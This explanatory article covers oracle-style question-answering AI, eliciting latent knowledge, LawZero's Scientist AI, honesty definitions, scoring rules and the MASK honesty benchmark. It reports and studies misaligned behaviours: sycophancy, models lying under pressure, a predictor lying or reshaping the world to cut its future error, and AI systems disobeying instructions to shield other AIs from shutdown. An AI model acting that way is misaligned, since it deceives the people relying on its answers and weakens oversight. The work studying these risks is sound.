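# Question-answering AI that truthfully reports what its model of the world predicts

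## What the system is and where the idea came from

A question-answerer is an AI system whose only intended output is answers to questions. AI safety researchers have in mind a kind that has a predictive model of the world, has no aims of its own, and states in ordinary language what the model predicts. Older texts call it an oracle. Nobody has yet shown a system that meets the whole description. Researchers have worked on pieces of it for more than a decade, and LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, now has a detailed proposal. The idea is attractive because people could use the knowledge of a very capable AI without giving it power to act.

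### The parts of the system

Suppose engineers use the system to monitor an earth dam above a town. Every hour, it receives gauge readings of the reservoir level, the water pressure inside the embankment and the flow from the drains at its foot, along with camera footage of the outer face. A crack has begun to open inside the embankment, where nobody can see it and no instrument is nearby. The engineers want to know whether the dam will hold.

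The world model is the part of the system that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. Suppose the drain flow has risen slowly for nine days while the reservoir level stayed the same. Sound embankments rarely behave like that, so a good world model will raise its probability of an internal crack, even though no reading is labelled "crack". The world model's contents are numbers, and they need not include anything an engineer would recognise as the idea of a crack.

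The reporter is the part that turns the world model's content into an answer in human language. If an engineer types "Will the dam hold until Sunday?", the reporter might answer, "Probably, but there is a 30% chance it will fail, most likely through a crack on the left side."

The world model and the reporter can be parts of one neural network. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay introduction by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes how engineers can attach two "heads", or output stages, to a shared body so that both draw on the same stored information. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind LawZero's proposal, nearly merges the two parts, since its system takes in a plain-language statement and returns a probability. The distinction still matters because the world model may be mistaken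 about the dam, or it may be right and the reporter may misstate it, and people in the control room could not tell which had happened.

### How such a system learns

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, often billions of them. Training is the process of adjusting those numbers until the outputs are good, and it needs a measure of how bad an output is. That measure is the loss. A common choice for probabilities is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what actually happened:

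loss = −ln(p)

Suppose the system gave a 90% probability to "the drain flow will rise tomorrow", and the flow rose. The loss is −ln(0.9), about 0.11. If the system had given 20%, the loss would have been −ln(0.2), about 1.61. A training procedure called gradient descent works out which small change to each adjustable number would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process with the next batch of examples.

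People don't have to mark predictions about gauges, because the next day's reading shows whether they were right. Training the reporter is harder because people have to supply questions paired with correct answers. The engineers can do this for questions they can settle, such as whether a gate was open on Tuesday or whether there is water on the outer face in a given picture.

Researchers care about how the system behaves on questions outside its training set. They call this generalization, which means applying what it learned in training to new cases. Low training loss does not guarantee good generalization, because many different rules can fit the same examples. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model rewarded for answering that nothing happens when you break a mirror or step on a crack in the pavement, and that anyone who says otherwise is superstitious. The model may have learned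 to give that reply to every question, including one about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. More varied examples eliminate that rule but may leave another, such as giving whatever answer would win the most votes on a public question site.

In the dam example, people can observe the gauge readings and camera pictures, so they can grade predictions about them. The crack is a latent variable, meaning a fact that the people asking cannot observe directly and so cannot use to grade answers. Some latent variables are revealed later. The engineers may drill into the embankment, or it may fail, and people then learn the answers to a few old questions. But when someone asks about the crack, nobody can check the reply, so its truthfulness depends on how the reporter generalizes from questions that people could check. The reporter may be a direct translator, which reports what the world model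 represents as true, or a human simulator, which reports what a human evaluator would believe. The two can earn identical marks on the checkable questions and still give different answers about the crack.

### From oracles to Scientist AI

LessWrong's reference entry *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), an early full treatment of the idea, defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The paper considers a superintelligent oracle, far beyond human ability and with possibly flawed goals, and much of it is about how to control such a system. According to LessWrong's summary, it covers physical confinement ("boxing"), the risk that the oracle wins over its keepers, and which questions are safe to ask. Armstrong and his colleagues acknowledge in the abstract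 that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges".

At about the same time, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. In his account, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, both kinds of AI calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate effects and the runners-up, while the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky's tool resembles the question-answerer at the dam, but it searches for the best action, whereas a pure predictor only estimates what would follow from an action that somebody else has named.

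Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented these ideas together as four "castes" of AI. Katja Grace's reading group guides to the book, *Superintelligence 15* and *Superintelligence 16*, repeat his definitions, and the dam example shows how the castes differ.

| Caste | What it does | At the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | Gives the chance of failure by Sunday |
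| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next | Lowers the reservoir two metres when told to, then stops |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own, possibly towards long-range objectives | Runs the gates all year to protect the valley |
| Tool | Does its work without goal-directed behaviour, by design | Computes the pressure that a given water level would cause |

Bostrom's castes overlap. He allowed that an oracle could be a tool with nothing agent-like about it, or a rational agent that can act only by giving answers. A pocket calculator is a harmless oracle, superhuman within a narrow field. Grace suggested sorting the castes along two scales, how far the AI acts on a set of preferences and how much say people keep over what it does, but found that oracles and tools still did not fit neatly. Bostrom also thought that each caste could more or less emulate the others, so they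 differ almost entirely in how people control them, not in what they could ultimately do. He did not think it was obvious how the castes rank in safety, since even an oracle that works exactly as intended can be used by someone with bad intentions.

A question-answering AI without aims is a tool-like oracle. From the start, people disputed whether such an oracle could be powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that a system needs goals even to decide how to think about a question.

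In 2021 the discussion moved from confining a finished superintelligence to training an honest one. Paul Christiano, who had recently founded the Alignment Research Center, considered an AI that learns a task, such as making money, while also learning to answer questions about the world. People supply training answers only for questions they can reliably settle. If the system buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should tell its owners about the merger. Christiano wanted its answers to make available any fact about the world that it uses in its task, but he was not asking it to explain the purchase. By his account, many optimists in machine learning expected sufficiently capable models to generalize this way on their own, while many alignment researchers doubted the entire project. His centre later published a technical report and held a contest on how to train a system to report honestly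 what it knows about latent variables, a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

In *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021), Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, asked anyone with a plan for training a safe AI to state a training goal and a training rationale. The goal describes the kind of algorithm the finished model should run, and the rationale explains why training is expected to produce that algorithm rather than another. His examples of training goals include truthful question-answerers; corrigible agents, which accept correction from people; myopic agents, whose goals extend only over a short horizon; and simulators, which model some other process. Scoring well on our questions is not a training goal in Hubinger's sense, since a direct translator and a human simulator may both score well.

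The largest current effort is LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, announced on 3 June 2025. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* presents it as an alternative to the large companies' investment in AI agents. Its project is "Scientist AI", a system that learns to understand the world and make statistical predictions about it without taking independent action. Bengio and colleagues write that earlier work mostly tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas they propose to train the system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all.

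Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's optimism rose "by a big margin" within a year in the process, though he admits that few people who work on catastrophic AI risk share it. But he told an interviewer in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that he now expects things to go wrong sooner, and that LawZero had therefore turned towards shorter-term research goals.

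### What people want it for

Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system for forecasting, for hypothesis generation and scientific work, and as a guardrail inside systems that do act. At the dam, the question about Sunday is an example of forecasting. For scientific work, the engineers would ask which explanations fit the rising drain flow and how probable each is, then decide where to drill.

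The guardrail matters most to safety researchers. Suppose the operator has put an AI agent in charge of the gates, and the agent proposes to open them fully tonight. A separate program first queries the question-answerer for the probability that people downstream will drown if the gates open, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Astral Codex Ten describes the same use more bluntly, as asking whether an action will lead to murder and, if the answer is yes, retraining the system that proposed it. Goldman reports that Bengio sees Scientist AI serving here as an independent layer of oversight over more powerful agents.

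Serving as a guardrail is harder for the system than its other uses. The guardrail has to be right about harms that have not happened, and it judges proposals from an agent that may understand the dam better than the engineers do. Engineers will discover a poor forecast of next week's drain flow within a week, but if the guardrail wrongly clears an action, the first sign may be the flood. It protects only against harms that somebody asks about. It also doesn't stop people from misusing honest predictions. Bengio and colleagues leave such misuse outside their safety argument, and according to Goldman, LawZero relies on its board and governance to help prevent it.

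### Why a chat assistant is not an example

Chat assistants also answer questions in plain language, often correctly, but they differ from this system in their training. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the usual method as training a model to imitate human text, then rewarding it for answers that users approve of.

A model trained to imitate human writing tends to produce likely text, which may not be true. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that when people asked language models of the GPT-3 period what happens if you break a mirror, weaker models answered that the mirror is broken. More advanced ones answered seven years of bad luck, which is how writing about broken mirrors tends to continue. Alexander supposed, without testing it, that the same advanced model would call the belief a superstition if asked directly. Present assistants handle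 such questions easily, but the example still shows that a system can contain the right information and give a different answer because its training favoured that answer.

Companies then add reinforcement learning, in which the system produces many responses and receives a reward or a penalty for each. When the reward comes from human ratings, it depends on what the raters think of an answer, so a rater who cannot see a crack in a dam will give "the dam is sound" the same mark whether or not it is true. Bengio and colleagues cite sycophancy, or telling users what they would like to hear, as a current result. A further round of reinforcement learning rewards success at tasks. According to TIME, developers set problems with checkable answers, for instance in mathematics or programming, and reward the series of actions that reaches the solution. This is a sensible way to make a capable agent,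 and it selects outputs for their effects.

LawZero claims that this training recipe produces hidden goals, but it has a rival design to promote, and describing the recipe is not enough evidence for the claim. TIME noted in June 2025 that almost all known cases of models misleading people or evading shutdown came from contrived experiments, though reports from ordinary use had begun to appear. Even if LawZero's claim is wrong, chat assistants differ from the system described here because training on ratings and task success does not specifically reward the answer that matches the system's own world model. An assistant's good record on checkable questions therefore gives the engineers little reason to trust its answer about the crack.

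To rely on the answer, the engineers would need the system to be honest, meaning that it reports the state of the crack to which its world model assigns the highest probability. They would also need it to have no goals, because a system with goals might choose its answer to influence what they do. And they would need to understand the answer, because an honest report in terms that have no equivalent in their vocabulary wouldn't help them decide whether to evacuate the town.

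## Truthful, honest and calibrated answers

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the system considers most probable. A system is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the things it gives a 70% chance happen. Checking this requires many stated probabilities. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

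Suppose the world model is overconfident, and only 80% of the embankments it rates as 95% likely to be sound are sound. It gives that rating to the embankment above the town, which has a crack. The reporter answers, "It is sound, and I am 95% sure." This answer is honest, but it is false and its confidence is badly calibrated. Now suppose the embankment has no crack, but the world model gives an 80% chance that it has one. The reporter says the embankment is certainly sound because the engineers expect to hear that. This answer happens to be true, but it is dishonest, and a reporter that says "certainly" whatever the evidence will not be calibrated.

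A system can be calibrated without reporting what its world model predicts. Suppose 30 of 100 dams will fail, and the world model has correctly sorted the dams into 50 with a 50% chance of failing and 50 with a 10% chance. If the reporter gives every dam a 30% chance, it is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the dams do fail. But its answers are dishonest because they leave out which dams are more likely to fail, and none of them is a true statement about whether a particular dam will fail.

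### Formal definitions

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines truthfulness and honesty precisely using causal influence diagrams, graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects and the system's answer is one of the nodes. One diagram, M*, describes how the environment really works, and another, Mᴬ, describes how the system represents the environment. Each question is about one variable, Y, such as whether the embankment has a crack, and the answer gives a value, y, for that variable.

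Under their Definition 5, the answer y is truthful if and only if Y = y. Only the real environment matters. Under Definition 6, the answer is honest if and only if no other value is more probable according to Mᴬ, given what the system observes:

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations), for every possible value ŷ

A system counts as truthful or honest only if all its answers are, including those it would give if circumstances changed. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system isn't mistaken about its own observations. They set aside ontology mismatch by assuming that M* and Mᴬ contain the same variables.

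Definition 6 requires only the system's best guess, not its confidence. If the world model gives the dam a 30% chance of failing, "It will hold" is the honest answer, and it would still be honest at 49%, but engineers deciding whether to evacuate need to know the probability. Friedl and colleagues recognise that someone asking about an uncertain matter may want the system's probability, its expected value or its best guess, and they say the definition of honesty would have to change accordingly. They chose the best guess partly because current language models mostly assert facts and seldom give probabilities. For a system that does give probabilities, the natural counterpart is to require the stated probability to equal the one in Mᴬ.

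### When honest answers are also true

An honest answer can be wrong because the evidence is poor or because the system misreads it. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and he repeats one of their rare mistakes. Nobody in his position could have done better. Another has linesmen who are always right, but he thinks they have taken bribes, so he ignores a correct report and disallows a valid goal. He has all the information he needs but misreads it because his model of the situation is wrong.

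Their Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that rule out both kinds of mistake. The evidence must put the system "in a position to correctly guess" Y, meaning that, whatever the system observes, one value is the most likely and that value is almost always the right one. Friedl and colleagues prove that this strict condition is equivalent to the evidence giving the right answer a probability of 1 in the real environment. The system must also be capable enough that its regret, written δ, stays small however the environment shifts. Regret is the expected score that the system loses compared with the best possible way of answering.

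The proof relies on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's earlier result that a system which does nearly as well as possible under all such shifts must have a nearly correct causal model. Its probabilities are off by at most Cδ, for some constant C. The right answer has probability 1 in M*, so it has probability at least 1 − Cδ in Mᴬ. If Cδ is less than one half, the right answer has more than half of the probability, so the system's best guess is always correct. The honest ways of answering are then exactly the truthful ones.

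The theorem covers almost all environments with a single decision and a single score, provided that the best way of answering depends on the state of the world and that the answer affects the score only directly. A forecast that makes the engineers lower the reservoir violates the last condition. The evidence condition will often fail at the dam too. If the same drain readings come from a cracked embankment three times in ten and from a sound one otherwise, even the most capable system will sometimes guess wrong. The theorem is more useful where the evidence determines the answer but people cannot interpret it, for example if a faint pattern across thousands of readings occurs only when there is a crack. Those are also the questions on which people would gain most from a system better than themselves.

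Training a system by rewarding true answers also encourages honesty, because the system gets the highest expected reward by giving its best guess, even if the guess turns out wrong. People can do this without looking inside the system, at least on questions they can check. However, Friedl and colleagues prove that such training cannot guarantee honesty on other questions.

### Scoring a probability

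If the engineers want a probability, they need a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a loss. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect the lowest loss by stating the probability it actually holds. Squared error is a common example. Count the outcome as 1 if the dam fails and 0 if it holds, and let q be the stated probability of failure:

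loss = (q − outcome)²

Suppose the world model gives the dam a 30% chance of failing. The expected loss is the loss in each case, weighted by how probable the case is:

- Reporting 30%: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21
- Reporting 10%: 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.243 + 0.007 = 0.25

The reassuring answer has a higher expected loss than the honest one. If the world model's probability is p and the reporter states q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The reporter can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. The logarithmic loss used to train predictors is also proper, meaning that honest reports minimize its expected value. When p is 30%, the expected logarithmic loss is about 0.61 for reporting 30% and 0.76 for reporting 10%.

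Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a developer used the distance between q and the outcome as the loss, without squaring it. If the system's model put the probability at 30%, reporting 30% would have an expected loss of 0.42 and reporting 0% would have only 0.30, so training would favour a system that reported no danger to the engineers.

A proper scoring rule rewards informative answers as well as calibrated ones. The reporter that gives 30% to every one of the hundred dams has an average squared error of 0.21. If it reported the world model's 50% and 10% instead, it would be equally well calibrated and its average squared error would fall to 0.17.

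Nobody can apply a scoring rule until the outcome is known, and the outcome for the crack may never be known. Friedl and colleagues also point out that a scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only when the score counts. The engineers will question the system after training has ended, when it gets no reward for an honest answer.

### Whether to demand truth or honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes standards of truthfulness, rather than honesty, for AI systems that talk to the public. A truthful system, in the paper's terms, states only what is true, and an honest one states only what it believes. An outsider can check a statement against the world, but checking honesty requires establishing what the system believes, and it is disputed whether "belief" applies to language models. A developer could evade an honesty rule by building a system too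 opaque for anyone to identify its beliefs. The parts of a large system may also differ in what they believe, just as a company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something her colleagues know to be false.

They also describe a problem they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a falsehood and also penalises dishonesty, a system can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe the falsehood. Suppose the dam's owner rewards calm reports while an inspector checks that the reports match the world model. Training might then lower the world model's probability of a crack. The reports would pass the inspection, but the engineers would lose both the good prediction and an honest report of it.

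Perfect truthfulness is impossible, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods". A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where it should have been feasible for an AI system to recognise this. One test is whether other systems in the same position would have made more accurate statements. The test ignores the particular system's capability, because otherwise a company could excuse falsehoods by deploying a weak system. Hilton adopts the same target in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, a proposal he wrote while at OpenAI, because ordinary falsehoods often show only that a model has reached the limits of its knowledge. He suggested, as a rough figure, that 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims in ordinary use should not be negligent falsehoods.

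The first argument for honesty is that a system can always achieve it. Friedl and colleagues note that truthfulness may be too much to ask of a system that doesn't know everything about its environment, but even such a system can report its best guess. A truthfulness standard also needs a judge who knows the truth. Evans and colleagues accept that evaluators should understand a topic at least as well as the system they are evaluating. Evaluators who don't must either penalise claims they cannot verify, and lose the benefit of the system's better understanding, or accept those claims and let the system lie. In 2021 they thought groups of human experts could still outperform AI on almost every question, but expected that to end if progress continued.

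A regulator who has to judge many companies' products can reasonably ask for true answers. There is no one to judge the answer about the crack, so the engineers can only ask for honesty and a good world model, and they have to find another way to gain confidence in each.

### Hard cases for the definitions

A sincere error, like the referees' bad calls, is honest but untruthful. It can also be negligent, depending on the evidence. Missing the crack was negligent if the drain readings were in the system's files and comparable systems would have raised the alarm. But nobody could blame the system if the crack had left no trace in any reading.

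A true statement can mislead. If a user asks whether the dam will hold, the system might reply that every gauge is within its permitted range. That could be true, and the world model could represent it as true, while the chance of failure is 30%. The formal definition of honesty doesn't cover this reply because the reply doesn't give a value for the variable in the question. Evans and colleagues would count it as truthful in a narrow sense. They call a system "broadly truthful" if it also avoids misleading people and is open about the limits of its knowledge. As a remedy, they propose asking the system follow-up questions, such as whether the user would change her mind after researching the topic for a day. This works only if the system both answers those questions and does so truthfully.

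A truthful system can leave out important facts, so the engineers must still think of the right questions. If they ask only about the left side of the embankment and the crack is on the right, the system can give truthful, honest and well-calibrated answers, and the town will still flood. Evans and colleagues deliberately allow systems to stay silent, because a duty to volunteer information is much harder to specify than a duty to avoid falsehoods. They compare avoiding falsehoods to soundness in logic, where everything stated is true, and volunteering information to completeness, where everything true can be stated.

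An ordinary question like "Is the dam safe?" may have several meanings. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each question refers to exactly one variable. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring an answer under each interpretation and weighting each score by how likely listeners are to interpret the question that way. Suppose 80% of listeners think the question is about this week and 20% think it is about the legal design standard. If "yes" has an accuracy of 0.7 under the first interpretation and 0.1 under the second, its overall score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. It would be better for the system to specify which question it is answering.

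The definitions are hardest to apply to contested moral claims, such as whether it is wrong to let people sleep below a dam with a 30% chance of failing. Definition 5 needs a variable with an actual value, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have one. If moral questions don't, no answer to them is truthful in this sense. A system might still give probabilities to moral statements and report them honestly, but no outcome would show whether they were calibrated. For factual questions on which reasonable people disagree, like the effect of minimum wages on employment, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfident statements and allow any view expressed with enough doubt. The same rule could extend to moral claims. The engineers could also ask a related factual question, such as what level of risk dam regulators usually permit.

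A refusal to answer contains no falsehood, so a system that refused every question would be perfectly truthful by Evans and colleagues' definition. They therefore want developers to aim for usefulness too. Friedl and colleagues' problem statement also requires a capable system that can answer questions. Saying "I won't answer that" differs from saying "I don't know", which is a claim about the system itself. If the world model gives a 30% chance of failure, the reporter is dishonest if it says it has no estimate.

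### Accuracy and honesty in language models

Early tests of language models did not separate honesty from knowledge. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, measures how readily models produce plausible misinformation. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *The MASK Benchmark* that larger models did worse at first, because they repeated more popular misconceptions, but that even larger ones later reversed the trend. They object to treating such scores as measures of honesty, since a model can improve its score just by knowing more.

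Their own benchmark compares what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. It has about 1,500 examples, 500 of which they keep private to detect models fitted to the public ones. Each example has a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a press statement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists scenarios in which the model may have to defend an earlier falsehood, invent statistics or mislead a user about facts it received privately.

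The researchers then ask about the same proposition neutrally, usually three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another language model converts the replies into values of the proposition, and a program compares them. A pressured answer that contradicts the belief is a lie, and a belief that contradicts the known answer is an inaccuracy. Evasive replies and inconsistent neutral answers count as neither.

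Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose lie rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of examples, GPT-4o lied in 44.5%, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0%. No model they charted was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, although the most capable ones were usually accurate more than 70% of the time. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

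Two checks give some reason to trust MASK's labels. When GPT-4o was asked afterwards, without the pressure, whether its earlier answer had been true, its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of cases. Manual labels for 150 examples agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. However, many prompts instruct the model to take a role or produce false material, so MASK partly measures willingness to follow a bad instruction.

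The best models now do much better, though the improvement is uneven. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party guide to Anthropic's published results, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%, while Code World Model, a model for programming, scored about 45%, close to the remaining models in the comparison. Teams may have run and scored the test differently, so small gaps between their figures mean little.

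Ren and colleagues suspected that honesty depends more on design and fine-tuning than on capability, and some interventions on existing models support this. In their tests, instructing Llama-2-7B to be honest raised its honesty score by 12.2 percentage points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal signals of Llama-3.3-70B as it writes raised its honesty from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The gains were smaller on prompts about statistics.

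Even a perfect score on MASK would not solve the engineers' problem. MASK uses only facts that people can verify, and it treats the answer a model gives without pressure as the model's belief. A human simulator that calls the embankment sound because the engineers think so would give the same answer with and without pressure, so MASK would not count the answer as a lie.

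## Answering questions compared with pursuing goals

A question-answering AI without goals would have no reason to use its answers to influence the engineers who consult it. Critics doubt that training can prevent a very capable system from having goals, or that even a system without goals would stay harmless once people used it.

### The three parts of agency

In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of LawZero's project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is its capacity to prefer some outcomes in the world and to favour behaviour that leads to them. Intelligence is its ability to learn, remember and reason. The more a system has of all three, the more agentic it is. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that removing any one of them would greatly reduce the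 danger.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Displays one number | None | Almost none |
| Chess engine | Chooses moves on a board | Strong: selects moves that lead to a win | High, but only at chess |
| Next-word predictor | Gives probabilities for the next word | None as a predictor, but it can imitate people who have goals | Broad |
| Chat assistant | Writes to people, and may search the web or run programs | Some, from training on approval and task success | Broad |
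| Question-answerer | Gives answers | None, if the design works | As high as possible |

Fornasiere and colleagues test for goal-directedness by asking whether a system favours one outcome over another when everything else is equal. A chess engine favours winning, though the same program could just as easily play to lose. A classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic loss has no such preference unless its developer counts mistakes about one category twice.

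Suppose the dam's owner doubles the loss whenever the dam fails, to discourage missed warnings. If the world model gives a 30% chance of failure, the expected loss is now −2 × 0.3 × ln(q) − 0.7 × ln(1 − q), where q is the stated probability. This is lowest at q = 0.6/1.3, so the reporter learns to output 46%. The engineers may well want to be cautious, but they could instead evacuate at a lower probability and still have an accurate forecast for their other decisions.

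The next-word predictor is the hardest system to classify as answering questions or pursuing goals. As a model of text, it has no goals. But people write to persuade, sell or organise, so a program that repeatedly picks a likely next word from the model can produce the text that an agent with such goals would write. Companies can make the system more goal-directed by training the model to follow instructions, by using reinforcement learning, or by building other software around it.

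### What each kind of training rewards

A neural network gets its preferences, if it has any, from training, so it matters what the training score measures, and especially whether the score depends on the answer's effects.

| Training signal | What earns a high score | Does the score depend on what happens after the answer? | Behaviour it favours at the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | Giving a high probability to the word the author used | No, the text already exists | Writing what a typical inspection report would say |
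| Human approval | Giving an answer that raters like | Yes, on how the raters react | Reassuring people who cannot see the crack |
| Task outcome | Taking actions that reach a set result | Yes, on what the actions cause | Keeping the town dry, or making it look dry to whoever keeps score |
| Accuracy on fixed data | Giving a high probability to what the records show | No, the records already exist | Stating the probability that the evidence supports |

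Even a small reward for human approval, which Bengio and colleagues count as a reward for an answer's effects, can distort a forecast. Suppose the raters mostly care about accuracy but also like good news, so that a stated failure probability q earns this score:

score = −(q − outcome)² + 0.4 × (1 − q)

If the honest probability is 30%, the expected scores are:

- Reporting 30%: −0.21 + 0.28 = 0.07
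- Reporting 10%: −0.25 + 0.36 = 0.11
- Reporting 0%: −0.30 + 0.40 = 0.10

The best report is 10%. With this score, the best report is 20 percentage points below the honest probability, or zero if the honest probability is under 20%. Engineers who knew about the bias could correct a report of 10% by adding the 20 points back, but they could not correct a report of 0%, because the honest probability might be 2% or 19%.

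Rewarding accuracy can cause similar trouble if the reward covers future predictions. In a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that an oracle trained to predict well for as long as possible could gain by lying now if the lie led people to give it more computing power. He said it could also gain by making the world easier to predict, whether by lying or by killing everyone.

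Suppose the engineers ask the system every day for ten days whether the drain flow will rise, and the honest answer is always 30%. Honest reports have an expected squared error of 0.21 a day, or 2.1 in total. If the system instead says 100% on the first day, its expected error that day is 0.7, but the alarmed engineers empty the reservoir, which makes the other nine forecasts trivial and keeps the expected total at about 0.7. A system that minimises its total error will therefore lie, while one that makes each answer as accurate as possible, without regard to later ones, will say 30%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls the second kind of predictor myopic.

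Training on fixed records avoids this incentive, because no answer can change what a gauge recorded last year. LawZero requires its whole training process to be consequence-invariant, so that it never rewards or selects a system for what its answers cause. This rules out even training two versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out better after release, because that would select for consequences.

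Next-word prediction meets this requirement when the text is fixed, though it rewards likely text instead of honest answers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he suspects this training also passes on human drives such as self-preservation. He cited experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown, which is humanlike behavior with no obvious benefit to the system doing it. The experiments don't settle whether next-word prediction caused this behavior, because advanced assistants have usually also gone through reinforcement learning.

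### The argument that a predictor is safe

The case for a question-answerer without goals combines three claims:

1. Large deliberate harm requires outputs chosen for their consequences.
2. Training that never scores consequences does not produce a system that chooses outputs in this way.
3. A system that can only answer questions has little reach in the world.

Bengio and colleagues defend the first claim by describing goal-directed behaviour from the outside, as behaviour that reliably produces a result that undirected behaviour would almost never reach. To flood the town by deception, the system would have to reassure the operator on Monday and the inspector on Tuesday, then clear every dangerous gate movement that the guardrail queried, while keeping all its answers consistent. If this takes 20 false reassurances and the system makes each mistake independently with a probability of 10%,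 the chance of it making all 20 is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

Real mistakes are often correlated. If the training records contain no dam with this kind of crack, the system may get all 20 answers wrong for the same reason, and the town floods even though nothing was aiming to flood it. Bengio and colleagues treat the question of whether the data are good enough to reveal a hazard as a separate one. Their argument is about deliberate harm, so the engineers would need other reasons to trust the system's knowledge of dams.

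### Predicting an agent that has goals

A predictor can also produce harmful text without choosing it for its consequences, by predicting what a harmful agent would write. Hubinger, Jermyn and their co-authors consider this the major difficulty in using language models as predictors. They imagine giving a model the beginning of a document, such as the title of an excellent research paper. The model infers what sort of world would contain that document and predicts how it continues.

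Chess illustrates the difficulty. In 1990, the most likely explanation for an exceptionally strong game was that two exceptional people had played it. By 2022, such a game was almost certainly played by a computer. As AI systems improve, a request for outstanding work more often amounts to a request to imitate an AI.

Suppose the engineers ask a next-word predictor to continue a document headed "A repair plan better than any engineer has produced". Suppose also that only one repair plan in 1,000 comes from an AI, but an AI's plan is 5,000 times as likely as a human's to be that good. The odds that an AI wrote the document are 0.001 × 5,000 to 0.999 × 1, or about five to one. If the model also assigns some probability to that AI being hostile, it may predict a plan designed to look good to the engineers but destroy the dam.

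Predicting what a hostile AI would say can be dangerous even if the predictor is less capable than that AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a human researcher who tries his best to say what a hostile superintelligence would say, and whose advice nobody should follow. The danger also doesn't require examples of such an AI in the training text, as long as the model can infer that one could exist. They give one real sample, an essay on the future of AI by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which ended with a line crediting "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, and they note that later training may have taught the model to describe itself as an AI.

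The main remedy is to word the request so that a human author becomes more likely, for example by describing a world where powerful AI is improbable. This can never reduce the risk of an AI author to zero, because a predictor of this kind accepts only observations as input. Engineers can show it a page with an early date, but the date doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the page. Predicting people also limits the method to roughly what people can do.

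A system that gives probabilities for factual statements is less exposed. The engineers would describe a repair and ask for the probability that the dam will hold afterwards, so they would get a number instead of a hostile agent's prose. The system can still account for a saboteur's plans in its estimate, just as a detective can. It becomes more exposed again if someone asks what an agent would do. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore stop public users from asking about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

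### Goals that arise during training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, challenged the idea that a system has only the goals its training rewards. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a good shape. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches through possible values for a network's parameters. It may find values that make the network an optimizer too, and they call such a network a mesa-optimizer.

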